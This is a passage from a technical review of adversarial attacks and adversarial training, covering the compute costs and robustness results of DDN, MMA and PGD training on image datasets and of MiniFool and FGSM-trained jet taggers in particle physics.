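| 4 | yes | 0.995 | (0.99, 0.13) | error |

The gradient steps turn the change in the right direction while the radius shrinks. At iteration 6 the radius drops to 0.898, and the model is correct again. From then on the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the attack tries a slightly shorter change with each pair of steps. By iteration 43 it has found an adversarial example with a change of length 0.901.

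A penalty attack adjusts c once per optimisation, whereas DDN adjusts its radius after every step, using the prediction from the forward pass it has already run. In the compute formula N × E × (1 + S × K), S falls to 1, as it is for PGD.

γ limits how far the radius can move in a given number of steps. The smallest possible change to an image is one brightness level in one pixel value, a length of 1/255, or about 0.004. With γ = 0.05, 100 steps can shrink the radius from 1 to 0.006, close to that minimum. Covering the same range in fewer steps would need a larger γ, which would make the search near the boundary coarser.

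### Speed on three datasets

Rony and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The Carlini–Wagner attack could stop early, so it used fewer than its maximum of 90,000 gradient evaluations per image.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner: evaluations, time, average length | DDN, 100 steps: evaluations, time, average length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007; 857 s; 1.40 | 100; 1.5 s; 1.46 |
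| CIFAR-10 | 36,009; 1,793 s; 0.154 | 100; 4.7 s; 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 21,309; 127,756 s; 0.47 | 100; 594 s; 0.38 |

On ImageNet, DDN cut the time from over 35 hours to under 10 minutes. The time fell by a factor of 215 and the number of gradient evaluations by a factor of 213, so nearly all the saving comes from fewer passes through the model. At this speed, attacking every ImageNet training image once would take about 9 days instead of five years.

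DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images at 100 steps and on none at 300. DeepFool was nearly as good on ImageNet, with an average length of 0.38, a 98.5% success rate and only 41 gradient evaluations. But it did much worse on robust models. Against the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, its changes had an average length of 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN with 1,000 steps. This matters because adversarial training is meant to make the attacked model robust.

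At nine days per pass, training for many epochs on one card is still too slow, and 100-step DDN takes ten times as much compute as ten-step PGD. Rony and colleagues trained only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Training with DDN

At every training step, Rony and colleagues ran DDN for 100 iterations against the current weights and trained only on the resulting images. They capped the length of the change at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. If the nearest error lay within the cap, they trained on it. Otherwise they shortened the change to the cap, so the remaining images all had a change of the same fixed length, much as in PGD training.

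The researchers trained the MNIST model this way for 50 epochs. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on ordinary images for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for only 30. The DDN stage needs about 150 million gradient evaluations (30 epochs × 50,000 images × 101 evaluations per image), compared with 10 million for the ordinary training. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 36,009 evaluations per image, the same stage would need about 54 billion.

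They compared their models with the public models of Mądry and colleagues, counting an image as correct only if it survived the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool and 1,000-step DDN:

| Dataset and L2 size | No adversarial training | PGD-trained baseline | DDN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
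| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained models were also more accurate on unchanged images, at 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10. Their robustness held up fairly well in later tests. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, report that the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy at L2 size 0.5 was 66.4% in the best outside evaluation, and their own attack lowered it to 65.5% on 1,000 images.

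The comparison with the baseline is less informative than it looks. As Pintor and colleagues note, Mądry and colleagues trained both of their models against L∞ attacks, with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. The DDN models trained against L2 attacks, and the test used L2 attacks. An L2 change of 0.5 can move a single pixel value by up to 127 levels, which the baseline never met in training. Pintor and colleagues measured the smallest successful change under both norms, and the ranking reverses. These are the medians for the best attack, with its settings tuned for each image:

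| Model | Median L2 change | Median L∞ change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained baseline | 1.23 | 0.330 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.50 | 0.226 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained baseline | 0.61 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.91 | 0.024 |

Each model is more robust under the norm it trained with. Rony and colleagues show that DDN works in training and gives good L2 robustness. To show that minimum-distance examples are better than fixed-budget ones, they would have needed a baseline trained with PGD under an L2 limit, on the same network and with the same number of gradient evaluations.

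### The case for a separate radius for each input

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) makes the theoretical case for minimum-distance examples. Ding and colleagues define an input's margin as its distance to the nearest error, and argue that training should increase margins directly. A fixed ε does this poorly because some images are clear and others ambiguous, so no single radius suits them all.

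Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and training uses an ε of 8. The worst change within the budget lies well past the boundary, and training can lower the loss there while the boundary stays at distance 2 or even moves closer. Ding and colleagues prove that fixed-budget training raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger. An update that lowers the loss exactly at the nearest error does increase the margin, provided the step is small enough.

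Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training applies this result. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the nearest error and trains on it, unless the margin exceeds a maximum, d_max. Misclassified images are used unchanged. The search runs PGD with the radius last found for that image, then bisects the line between the original and the PGD example to find where the label changes. The bisection needs only forward passes. Ding and colleagues mention DDN as a possible replacement for this search.

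They also used DDN to measure margins, running it for 1,000 steps on 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. At the end of L2 training with a fixed ε of 2.5, margins were below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images, compared with 20.4% with MMA. Fixed-budget training had pushed some margins past 2.5 while leaving many others near zero, as the theory predicts.

The accuracies under L∞ attacks show how much this helps. In the table, PGD-8 is PGD training with ε = 8 levels, and MMA-32 is MMA with d_max = 32. TRADES is a fixed-budget method that splits the training loss into one term for accuracy and another for robustness.

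| CIFAR-10 model | Unchanged | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | 24 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD-16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD-24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD-24, ε raised gradually | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

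MMA's clearest advantage is that it tolerates a poorly chosen setting. PGD training with ε = 24 produced a model no better than chance on the ten classes, while MMA with a d_max of 32 kept 84.4% accuracy on unchanged images. A developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be has some reason to prefer MMA.

### The case for a fixed budget

If the developer does know the size, most of this advantage disappears. PGD-8 and MMA-32 are within a percentage point of each other at 8 levels. Raising ε from zero over the first 50 epochs also kept PGD-24 from collapsing, with no extra computation per step, though its accuracy on unchanged images stayed well below MMA's. TRADES beat MMA-32 by almost six points at 8 levels, and MMA led only from 16 levels upwards. Ding and colleagues point out that a better loss and a better choice of radius are separate improvements that a developer could combine.

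Later testing widened the gap between MMA and TRADES. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, a public collection of robust models scored mainly with AutoAttack, lists the MMA model at 41.4% for 8 levels, nearly six points below the original figure, and the TRADES model at 53.1%, almost unchanged. In May 2026, MMA had the lowest score of the 75 robust models in that table. Part of the difference from TRADES is due to network size, since the MMA model is a WideResNet-28-4 and the TRADES model is the larger WideResNet-34-10. MMA also aims to raise the average margin rather than accuracy at 8 levels. Still, the original PGD tests evidently overestimated MMA's robustness.

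When the test is accuracy within a fixed budget, theory also supports training with that budget. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues matches what the test measures, and Danskin's theorem supports the weight update. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that DDN training has no such guarantee. DDN examples lie close to the decision boundary, where the correct label is nearly tied with another, so the loss is usually lower than at the worst point within the budget.

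Minimum-distance attacks have a stronger advantage in testing. Pintor and colleagues explain that a single run gives a model's accuracy at every budget, because the attack finds the smallest successful change for each image. A tester using a fixed-budget attack must run it again for each budget they want to test. A training step needs only one example per image, so it doesn't benefit from having results at every budget.

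### Faster attacks and further training experiments

DDN needs fewer than 100 steps on some models. When Pintor and colleagues used the best settings for each image, DDN came within 10% of its 1,000-query result after 13 queries on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. On the corresponding MNIST model, it took 136. A short DDN run can therefore take about as much computation as PGD on some models, but not on all of them.

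Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used such short runs on ImageNet. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common label. Its answer can be guaranteed, with high probability, to stay the same under any change below a certain length. They trained with 2 to 10 steps of either PGD or DDN on CIFAR-10, and with one step of PGD or two of DDN on ImageNet. Their best ImageNet classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 56% for L2 changes up to 0.5, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. With γ = 0.05, two steps can change DDN's radius by only about 10%, so two-step DDN is close to a fixed-budget attack.

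Pintor and colleagues' attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), extends DDN's approach to other norms, including L∞. It uses the logit difference, estimates the first radius from a linear approximation of the boundary, and adjusts the radius in smaller steps as it goes. It often came close to its final result in only 10 to 30 queries. Pintor and colleagues present FMN as a tool for testing. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches for better settings for it.

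*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) corrects the direction of DeepFool's changes. The attack runs DeepFool until the label changes, measures the gradient of the boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the change that lies along this gradient. It then repeats both stages. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the correction removes unnecessary sideways movement. On an ordinary ImageNet model, the attack used 37 gradient evaluations per image and found changes with a median length of 0.09, compared with 82,667 evaluations and a median length of 0.21 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

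Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used the attack in training, with at most six iterations per image. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images for 200 epochs and on adversarial ones for 60. Compared with Rony and colleagues' model, accuracy on unchanged images rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, and the average change that DDN needed to fool the network rose from 0.86 to 1.09. Under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5, however, accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher. The new model also had twice as many adversarial epochs and a cap of 2.6 on the length of the changes instead of 1, so the attack may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers took it as established that DDN training was more robust than PGD training, so they included no PGD-trained baseline, and the study doesn't show how their method compares with L2-limited PGD.

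Data and network size seem to matter more than the choice between the two kinds of attack. The best model that Croce and colleagues list for an L2 limit of 0.5 scores 85.0%, almost 19 points above Rony and colleagues' model. The higher-scoring model is a much larger network, and its training data included images generated by diffusion models.

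## Particle physics: the MiniFool attack and ten million simulated jets

Particle physicists attack their own classifiers even though no adversary is trying to fool these networks. Physicists train them on simulated collisions, because only a simulation records which particle produced which signal, and then use them on measurements from a real detector. The simulation is never exact, and *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) mentions approximations in the theory and errors in the detector's alignment and calibration. A network may therefore learn features that are absent from real data, and perform worse there than its test results suggest.

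Physicists check a simulation by comparing it with real data, looking at each input separately and at the correlations between pairs of inputs. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, point out that these checks can miss errors in the more complicated relationships that deep networks rely on. An adversarial attack estimates how much harm a small, hidden error could do. The estimate is pessimistic because a simulation's errors don't depend on the network, so they would rarely be in exactly the most damaging direction.

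Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) present MiniFool, a minimisation-based attack for particle physics. It measures the size of a change to the input relative to the experiment's measurement errors.

### The cost function and the attack parameter

MiniFool starts from an input x⁰ and looks for the changed input xᵃ with the lowest cost:

λ = η + β · (f − g)²

η = (1/N) · Σ ( (xᵢ⁰ − xᵢᵃ) / σᵢ )²

Here f is the probability that the network gives to the label it originally chose, and g is the value the attacker wants f to have, usually 0. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms and is normally 1. N is the number of input values, and σᵢ is the uncertainty of value i. If a sensor reading is uncertain by 2 units, a change of 1 unit adds (1/2)², or 0.25, to the sum. The optimiser is Adam, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

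The attacker can multiply all the uncertainties by one number, the attack parameter s:

σᵢ = s · σᵢ⁰

At s = 1 the uncertainties have their real values, σᵢ⁰. Multiplying the whole cost by s² turns the first term into the size of the change in units of the real uncertainties, and the second into βs² · (f − g)². The factor βs² then plays the same role as the constant C in earlier penalty attacks. Instead of searching for this constant, a MiniFool user can fix s at 1 and see whether the label changes.

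Suppose, as a simplification, that f drops from about 1 to about 0 at the decision boundary, and that reaching the boundary takes a root-mean-square change of D experimental uncertainties. The quantity being minimised is then about 1 if the input is left unchanged and (D/s)² if it crosses the boundary. Crossing gives the lower value only when s is greater than D, so the value of s at which the label flips is roughly the distance to the nearest error, measured in experimental uncertainties.

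MiniFool lets a physicist compare the change to an input with known errors. A plain L2 or L∞ norm doesn't allow this comparison, especially when the inputs mix momenta, angles and particle counts. It also treats precise and rough measurements alike. Flek and colleagues note that a covariance matrix can replace the separate σᵢ when the errors are correlated.

The comparison covers only the size of the change. Random errors in thousands of inputs would almost never point in the direction that the optimiser finds, so a flip at s = 1 doesn't mean that measurement error is likely to cause a flip.

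### Seven tau neutrinos

Flek and colleagues developed MiniFool for IceCube, a neutrino detector with 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. In 2024, the IceCube Collaboration reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of 0.5 events. One of the neural networks used to select the candidates separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. Its input is three images per event, each with 60 × 500 pixels that record how much light each sensor received over time.

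The attack changed only pixels with a recorded signal and assumed an uncertainty of 10% of each pixel's value, roughly the experimental error. In one simulated event, the network had mistaken an electron neutrino for a tau neutrino, and the attack lowered the tau score from 0.99 to 0.14. The largest change to any pixel was 2.2 standard deviations, which is not unusual among so many pixels.

Of the seven real candidates, one flipped at s = 1. The other six kept their label until s was near 10, which would require errors of about 100% in the pixel values, and the experiment rules out errors that large. Simulated electron neutrinos that the network had misclassified usually flipped at s = 1 or below, so the candidate that flipped at s = 1 behaves like background. This fits the original estimate of 0.5 expected background events, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one.

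Flek and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, where the score of a wrong label fell much faster than the score of a correct one as s rose. After the attack, the network labelled about 80% of the misclassified digits correctly. MiniFool can thus help physicists decide which individual classifications to trust, including those of real events whose true label nobody knows.

### The cost of ten million jets

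Flek and colleagues write that generating one adversarial example can take up to a few seconds on a typical workstation, depending on the size of the input and the network. This hardly matters for seven neutrino candidates, because trying 50 values of s on each takes less than 18 minutes at three seconds per attack.

Their other physics test used far more data. CMS, a large detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, records jets, which are narrow sprays of particles that come from quarks and gluons. A jet tagger is a classifier that identifies the kind of particle that produced each jet. The team trained DeepJet, a CMS tagger with more than 600 inputs, on 8 million simulated jets and validated it on another 2 million. They used ordinary training and applied MiniFool only to the finished network.

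Training on MiniFool examples would mean attacking every training jet. If each jet takes two seconds and the attacks run one after another, a single pass takes

8,000,000 × 2 s = 16,000,000 s, or about 185 days

Attacking the 2 million validation jets adds another 46 days. With new examples in every epoch, 30 epochs would take over 15 years for the training jets alone.

A graphics processor can work on many jets at once, so in practice the attacks would run in batches. Suppose a batch of 1,000 jets takes 20 seconds, ten times as long as a single jet. A pass over the training set then takes 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and 30 epochs take about eight weeks.

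Batching does not change the number of gradient evaluations. Because s is fixed in advance, the attack does not have to search for a constant, so each jet needs one evaluation per iteration plus one for the weight update. Flek and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations when they wanted the minimisation to converge fully. The table compares this with options that need less computation, for 8 million jets.

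| Training method | Gradient evaluations per jet | One epoch | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 8 million | 240 million |
| FGSM | 2 | 16 million | 480 million |
| MiniFool, 10 iterations | 11 | 88 million | 2.6 billion |
| MiniFool, 1,000 iterations | 1,001 | 8 billion | 240 billion |

Measuring robustness with the converged attack on the 2 million validation jets after each epoch would require up to 2 billion extra gradient evaluations. The attack would finish early on some jets, but it tends to take longest on the most robust ones, and training is meant to produce more of those.

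### Stopping after ten iterations

Flek and colleagues found the converged attack too slow to run on the full dataset, even for testing, so they ran only ten iterations there. They ran up to 1,000 iterations on only 200 selected jets, half tagged correctly and half wrongly, all with a confidence of at least 87%. At one value of s, those 200 jets need at most 200,000 gradient evaluations. A million jets need 10 million evaluations at ten iterations each, and would need a billion at 1,000 iterations each.

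The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect tagger and 0.5 for guessing. DeepJet scored 0.932 on unchanged jets. The ten-iteration attack lowered this to 0.887 at s = 0.0003 and to 0.752 at s = 1.

Ten iterations are too few to find the smallest plausible change. Adam's first step moves every input by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The gradient of η is zero at the unchanged input, so this first step is practically a small FGSM step. For scans over s, the team set the step size to 0.1 · s, so ten steps can move an input by about s, or one scaled uncertainty. The attack instead ends up close to a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of that size.

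The short version therefore loses most of what distinguishes MiniFool. If the attack converges without changing a label, every misclassification it could reach probably requires an implausibly large change to the input. If it stops after ten iterations, the label may be unchanged only because the attack needed more steps. The measured AUC is also probably too high.

Another weakness of the CMS test is that s has no physical meaning, as the team acknowledges. The uncertainties of DeepJet's 600 inputs are hard to determine, so the team scaled all the inputs to a common range and gave each the same uncertainty. Better uncertainty estimates would fix this without slowing the attack.

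Flek and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to study adversarial training with MiniFool, and that the attack's speed would currently limit such training to "relatively small data samples". A developer could use the ten-iteration version on millions of jets, but it offers little advantage over PGD.

### Jet taggers trained with FGSM

Stein and colleagues had already used FGSM for adversarial training on a dataset of this size. They trained on about 8.3 million jets, 72% of the 11.5 million they had simulated. Their network had 184 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units. It sorted jets into three classes: bottom-quark jets, charm-quark jets, and light jets, which come from lighter quarks or gluons.

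At every training step they moved each input by 0.01 of its standard deviation and trained only on the changed jets. When testing, they used shifts of up to 0.05 and left particle counts and missing values alone, because small shifts in those have no physical meaning. They also capped each change at 25% of the original value. The input histograms looked almost the same after the attack.

The ordinary network was still vulnerable. When set to let through 1% of light jets, it found 73% of bottom jets before the strongest attack and 60% after it. It became more vulnerable as training improved its performance on unchanged jets. Adversarial training reduced the damage from an FGSM attack, which lowered performance at separating charm from light jets by about 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. On unchanged jets the two networks were nearly equal, with AUCs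 of 0.759 and 0.757 for charm against light and 0.946 each for bottom against light.

The earlier tests of both networks used only FGSM, the attack used in training. In a later talk, *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, Stein (2022) showed results for other distortions, including random noise, a shift of all inputs up or down together, and FGSM examples made for a different network. Adversarial training helped in every case. These tests matter more to physicists than a stronger attack would, because such distortions look more like real simulation errors.

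A possible explanation is that the loss changes less around each jet. Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, varied two inputs of one randomly chosen jet over a grid of 500 × 500 values and computed the loss at each point. The loss varied less for the adversarially trained network, although it was generally lower for the ordinary network. This is weak evidence because it covers only one jet and two of the 184 input dimensions.

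FGSM moves every input by the same amount, however much the network depends on it. In the same study, Stein proposed using the gradient's actual values, scaled to a fixed length, so that more important inputs move further. This takes no more gradient evaluations than FGSM.

### Agreement between simulation and real data

Stein's talk also covered DeepJet itself, trained with FGSM at the same strength and with no input moved by more than 20%. These are the AUCs in simulation:

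| Task | Unchanged jets: ordinary, adversarial training | FGSM jets: ordinary, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light | 0.963, 0.960 | 0.886, 0.926 |
| Charm against bottom | 0.897, 0.884 | 0.722, 0.817 |
| Charm against light | 0.774, 0.763 | 0.577, 0.649 |

The larger network paid a small price in ordinary performance, mostly on the charm tasks. To see whether it gained anything on real collisions, the CMS team compared the taggers' scores on simulated jets with their scores on jets recorded in 2017. Nobody knows the true origin of a real jet, so physicists select events that should contain many jets of one kind. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical. The table gives its change after adversarial training, so a negative number means better agreement:

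| Task | Mostly light jets | Mostly charm jets | Mostly bottom jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom against light | −82% | −28% | −5% |
| Charm against bottom | −84% | +31% | +19% |
| Charm against light | −51% | −22% | −39% |

Agreement improved in seven of the nine cases, by far the most for light jets. The 31% increase in the charm selection arose because the new tagger did better on real jets than on simulated ones. Stein suggested that the attack strength, which suited light jets almost perfectly, was too high for charm jets, and that each kind of jet may need its own setting.

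Good agreement alone does not make a tagger useful, since one that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly. DeepJet's AUC fell by at most 0.013, so a general loss of discrimination is unlikely to explain the large improvements for light jets.

A newer network gave a similar result. In *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, Stein (2023) trained a Particle Transformer with and without FGSM and compared both versions on 2017 data. The two performed about equally in simulation, and the FGSM version agreed much better with the data. The test covered one selection of events, rich in light jets, and included only statistical uncertainties.

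Physicists could instead correct the tagger afterwards, as CMS already does with scale factors, which adjust the simulated tagging rates to match the measured ones. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, shows that this correction greatly improves the agreement between simulation and data, but also shows the tagger to be somewhat worse than simulated. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, therefore argues that a tagger must be robust to perform well after calibration.

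### The taggers CMS uses now

CMS has since made adversarial training part of its standard taggers. The first version of its Unified Particle Transformer, or UParT, trained on about 30 million jets for 30 epochs. *UParT* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the attack as the Rectified Normed Gradient Method, which is related to Stein's proposal and preserves the relative importance of the inputs. The attack uses one gradient per jet in each epoch and the weight update uses another, so training takes about 1.8 billion gradient evaluations. With 1,000 iterations of MiniFool per jet, it would take about 900 billion.

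CMS introduced the second version for its 2024 data. The CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) gives its training set as 70 million jets and compares it with earlier taggers. These are the shares of bottom jets that each one finds while wrongly accepting 1% or 0.1% of other jets:

| Tagger | Adversarial training | At 1% | At 0.1% |
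|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | no | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| RobustParT | yes | 81.7% | 68.7% |
| ParticleNet | no | 85.8% | 70.6% |
| UParT, version 1 | yes | 85.4% | 71.8% |
| UParT, version 2 | yes | 85.9% | 73.4% |

The taggers differ in design and training data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training on ordinary performance. It does show that a tagger trained this way can still perform best. In February 2026, *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) still described UParT as the experiment's best tagger for bottom and charm jets.

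### Attacks on correlations

Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with the MiniFool team, tried an attack without gradients in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*. They replace some of an event's values with values drawn at random from the histograms of the whole dataset. If the label doesn't change, they draw again, up to 100 times. The histogram of each input stays almost the same, while the correlations between the replaced inputs weaken or disappear.

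Each attempt needs only a forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 100 attempts are equivalent to roughly 33 gradient evaluations. For 8 million jets, that comes to the equivalent of at most about 270 million gradient evaluations per epoch, a thirtieth of what the converged MiniFool attack needs. The attempts are also independent, so they can run in parallel. By this count, the attack takes little enough computation for training on a large dataset, though it could still take about three times as much as ten-step PGD.

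Flek, Jung and colleagues used it more sparingly. They cut their training sets until performance suffered, generated one set of adversarial examples, and retrained the network from scratch on the reduced set and the adversarial examples together. For a jet tagger, they reduced 276,720 training jets to 60,878, and the added examples improved performance on unchanged test jets. For a small network that looks for Higgs bosons, nearly every method of adding data made performance worse. They did not measure how robust the retrained networks were to attack.

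The adversarial examples are also questionable as training data. If the attack replaces all of a jet's values, nothing from the original jet remains, yet the example keeps the original label. Replacing only some of the values reduces this problem.

Bechtle and colleagues later designed CONSERVAttack to preserve the correlations too. It uses the sign of the gradient to choose a direction for each input, tries several step sizes, and keeps the one that least disturbs the dataset's histograms and correlations. After ten iterations it had changed the label of 89% of events in a simulated Higgs dataset, averaged over ten networks.

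They then used the attack in training on about 150,000 events. In each of ten rounds, they attacked the original network with different settings, added the resulting examples to the training set, and trained a new network. The attacks need at most 15 million gradient evaluations in total, plus the checks on step sizes. The adversarial examples changed the label about 70% of the time before this training, and the same examples did so about 20% of the time afterwards.

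Nearly all of those test examples came from other networks of the same design, and none came from an attack on the newly trained network. The team chose this test partly because a simulation error would not be tailored to one network, and partly because robustness to direct attacks was very hard to achieve. They also trained a separate network to detect and remove adversarial events, after which only 5% to 8% of the examples were both undetected and successful. Training this detector does not require repeated attacks, but every event must pass through two networks.

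## Multi-step training on ImageNet and larger image sets

CMS can train its taggers on tens of millions of jets because it computes only one attack gradient per jet in each epoch. Image researchers have mostly preferred multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues made these practical in 2017 by no longer searching for the smallest change, which also removed the need to search for a constant.

The attack also needs few steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and used 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used the seven steps of 2 levels described earlier. Attacking all 60,000 MNIST training images therefore takes 2.4 million gradient evaluations per epoch, compared with up to 189 million for the L-BFGS attack. Attacking the CIFAR-10 training images takes 350,000.

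So few steps were enough because the loss rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of unchanged test images correctly and 93.2% under the attack used in training. An attack of 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, or 2,000 gradient evaluations per image, lowered accuracy only to 89.3%.

PGD training also works better with larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a residual network reached 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 79.4% on unchanged images. A version with layers ten times as wide reached 45.8% and 87.3%. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples, although they could learn the ordinary task. Training a robust network therefore takes more gradient evaluations per image and more computation for each evaluation.

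### Danskin's theorem

The attack supplies one damaging change per image, but training is supposed to lower the worst loss within the whole budget:

φ(θ) = the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

When the weights move, the worst change moves too, so it might seem that the weight update has to take this movement into account by differentiating through every step of the attack. Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. If the gradient of the loss is continuous and a single change δ* gives the maximum, then

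∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The developer can treat δ* as a constant and compute an ordinary weight gradient on the changed image.

The loss L = θδ − δ²/2 illustrates the theorem with one weight θ and one input change δ between −5 and 5. At θ = 3, the worst change is δ* = 3. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, so its slope at θ = 3 is 3. If δ is held constant at δ*, the slope of L with respect to θ is δ*, which is also 3.

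If the attack stops early at δ = 1, the computed slope is 1, so the update has the right direction but only a third of the right size. If the attack started at a bad random point and has only reached δ = −1, the computed slope is −1, and the update raises the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that this can happen when the attack's solution is far from the best one, and adds that people usually stop the search early anyway.

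Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, and the update makes progress against this weaker attacker. The argument does not cover the rest of the budget. For that, they relied on the experiment in which 100,000 random starts led to similar losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the same practical view that, although the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, the training generally works, at least against the kind of attack it used.

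Even with an exact search, a difficulty remains when several changes tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues stated in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of these changes lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, and that changes A and B to an image give the same loss. The weight gradient is (2, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. A step of 0.1 against the gradient at A moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at A falls by 0.5, but the loss at B rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.3. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by less. Moving against the average gradient, (0, 1), would lower both losses.

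Latorre and colleagues' correction combines the gradients of several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the calculation as a search for the best weighted combination. If each of M examples needs its own K-step attack, the work per image grows from K + 1 gradient evaluations to M × (K + 1). On CIFAR-10, the corrected method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common in image classifiers, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. So far, developers have been more concerned about the amount of computation than about this gap in the theory.

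### The first multi-step training on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image, at the usual size of 224 × 224, has 49 times as many pixels. Shafahi and colleagues report that seven-step training already took about four days on CIFAR-10 with one Titan X graphics card.

Two attempts at multi-step training on ImageNet used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one chosen wrong label. In 2018, Harini Kannan and colleagues trained with ten attack steps on 53 P100 graphics processors, which took 11 times the computation of ordinary training. Their baseline model kept only 3.1% accuracy under a 20-step targeted attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. In 2019, Cihang Xie and colleagues used 30 attack steps, 128 V100 processors and batches of 4,096 images. This took 31 times the computation of ordinary training, or about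 40 million gradient evaluations per epoch instead of 1.28 million. Their ResNet-101 kept 35.8% accuracy under targeted PGD with many steps.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so it is harder to resist than a targeted one. Defences against it are usually tested with smaller changes to the image. Even when each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels, an untargeted 50-step attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.05%.

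### "Free" adversarial training

A backward pass for the weights already runs through almost the whole network, and continuing it to the input takes little more work. Shafahi and colleagues use this to get the attack gradient and the weight gradient from the same pass. The difficulty is that one pass gives only one attack step, so their algorithm uses each batch m times in a row:

1. Add the current change δ to the images and run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the input.
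2. Update the weights.
3. Move each entry of δ by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat these steps until the batch has had m passes, then take the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

To offset the repetition, the algorithm goes through the dataset E/m times instead of E times. The total is N × (E/m) × m = N × E gradient evaluations, the same as ordinary training. With E = 96 and m = 4, the algorithm goes through ImageNet 24 times and uses about 123 million gradient evaluations. Two-step PGD training for 96 epochs would need 369 million, and 30-step training would need 3.8 billion.

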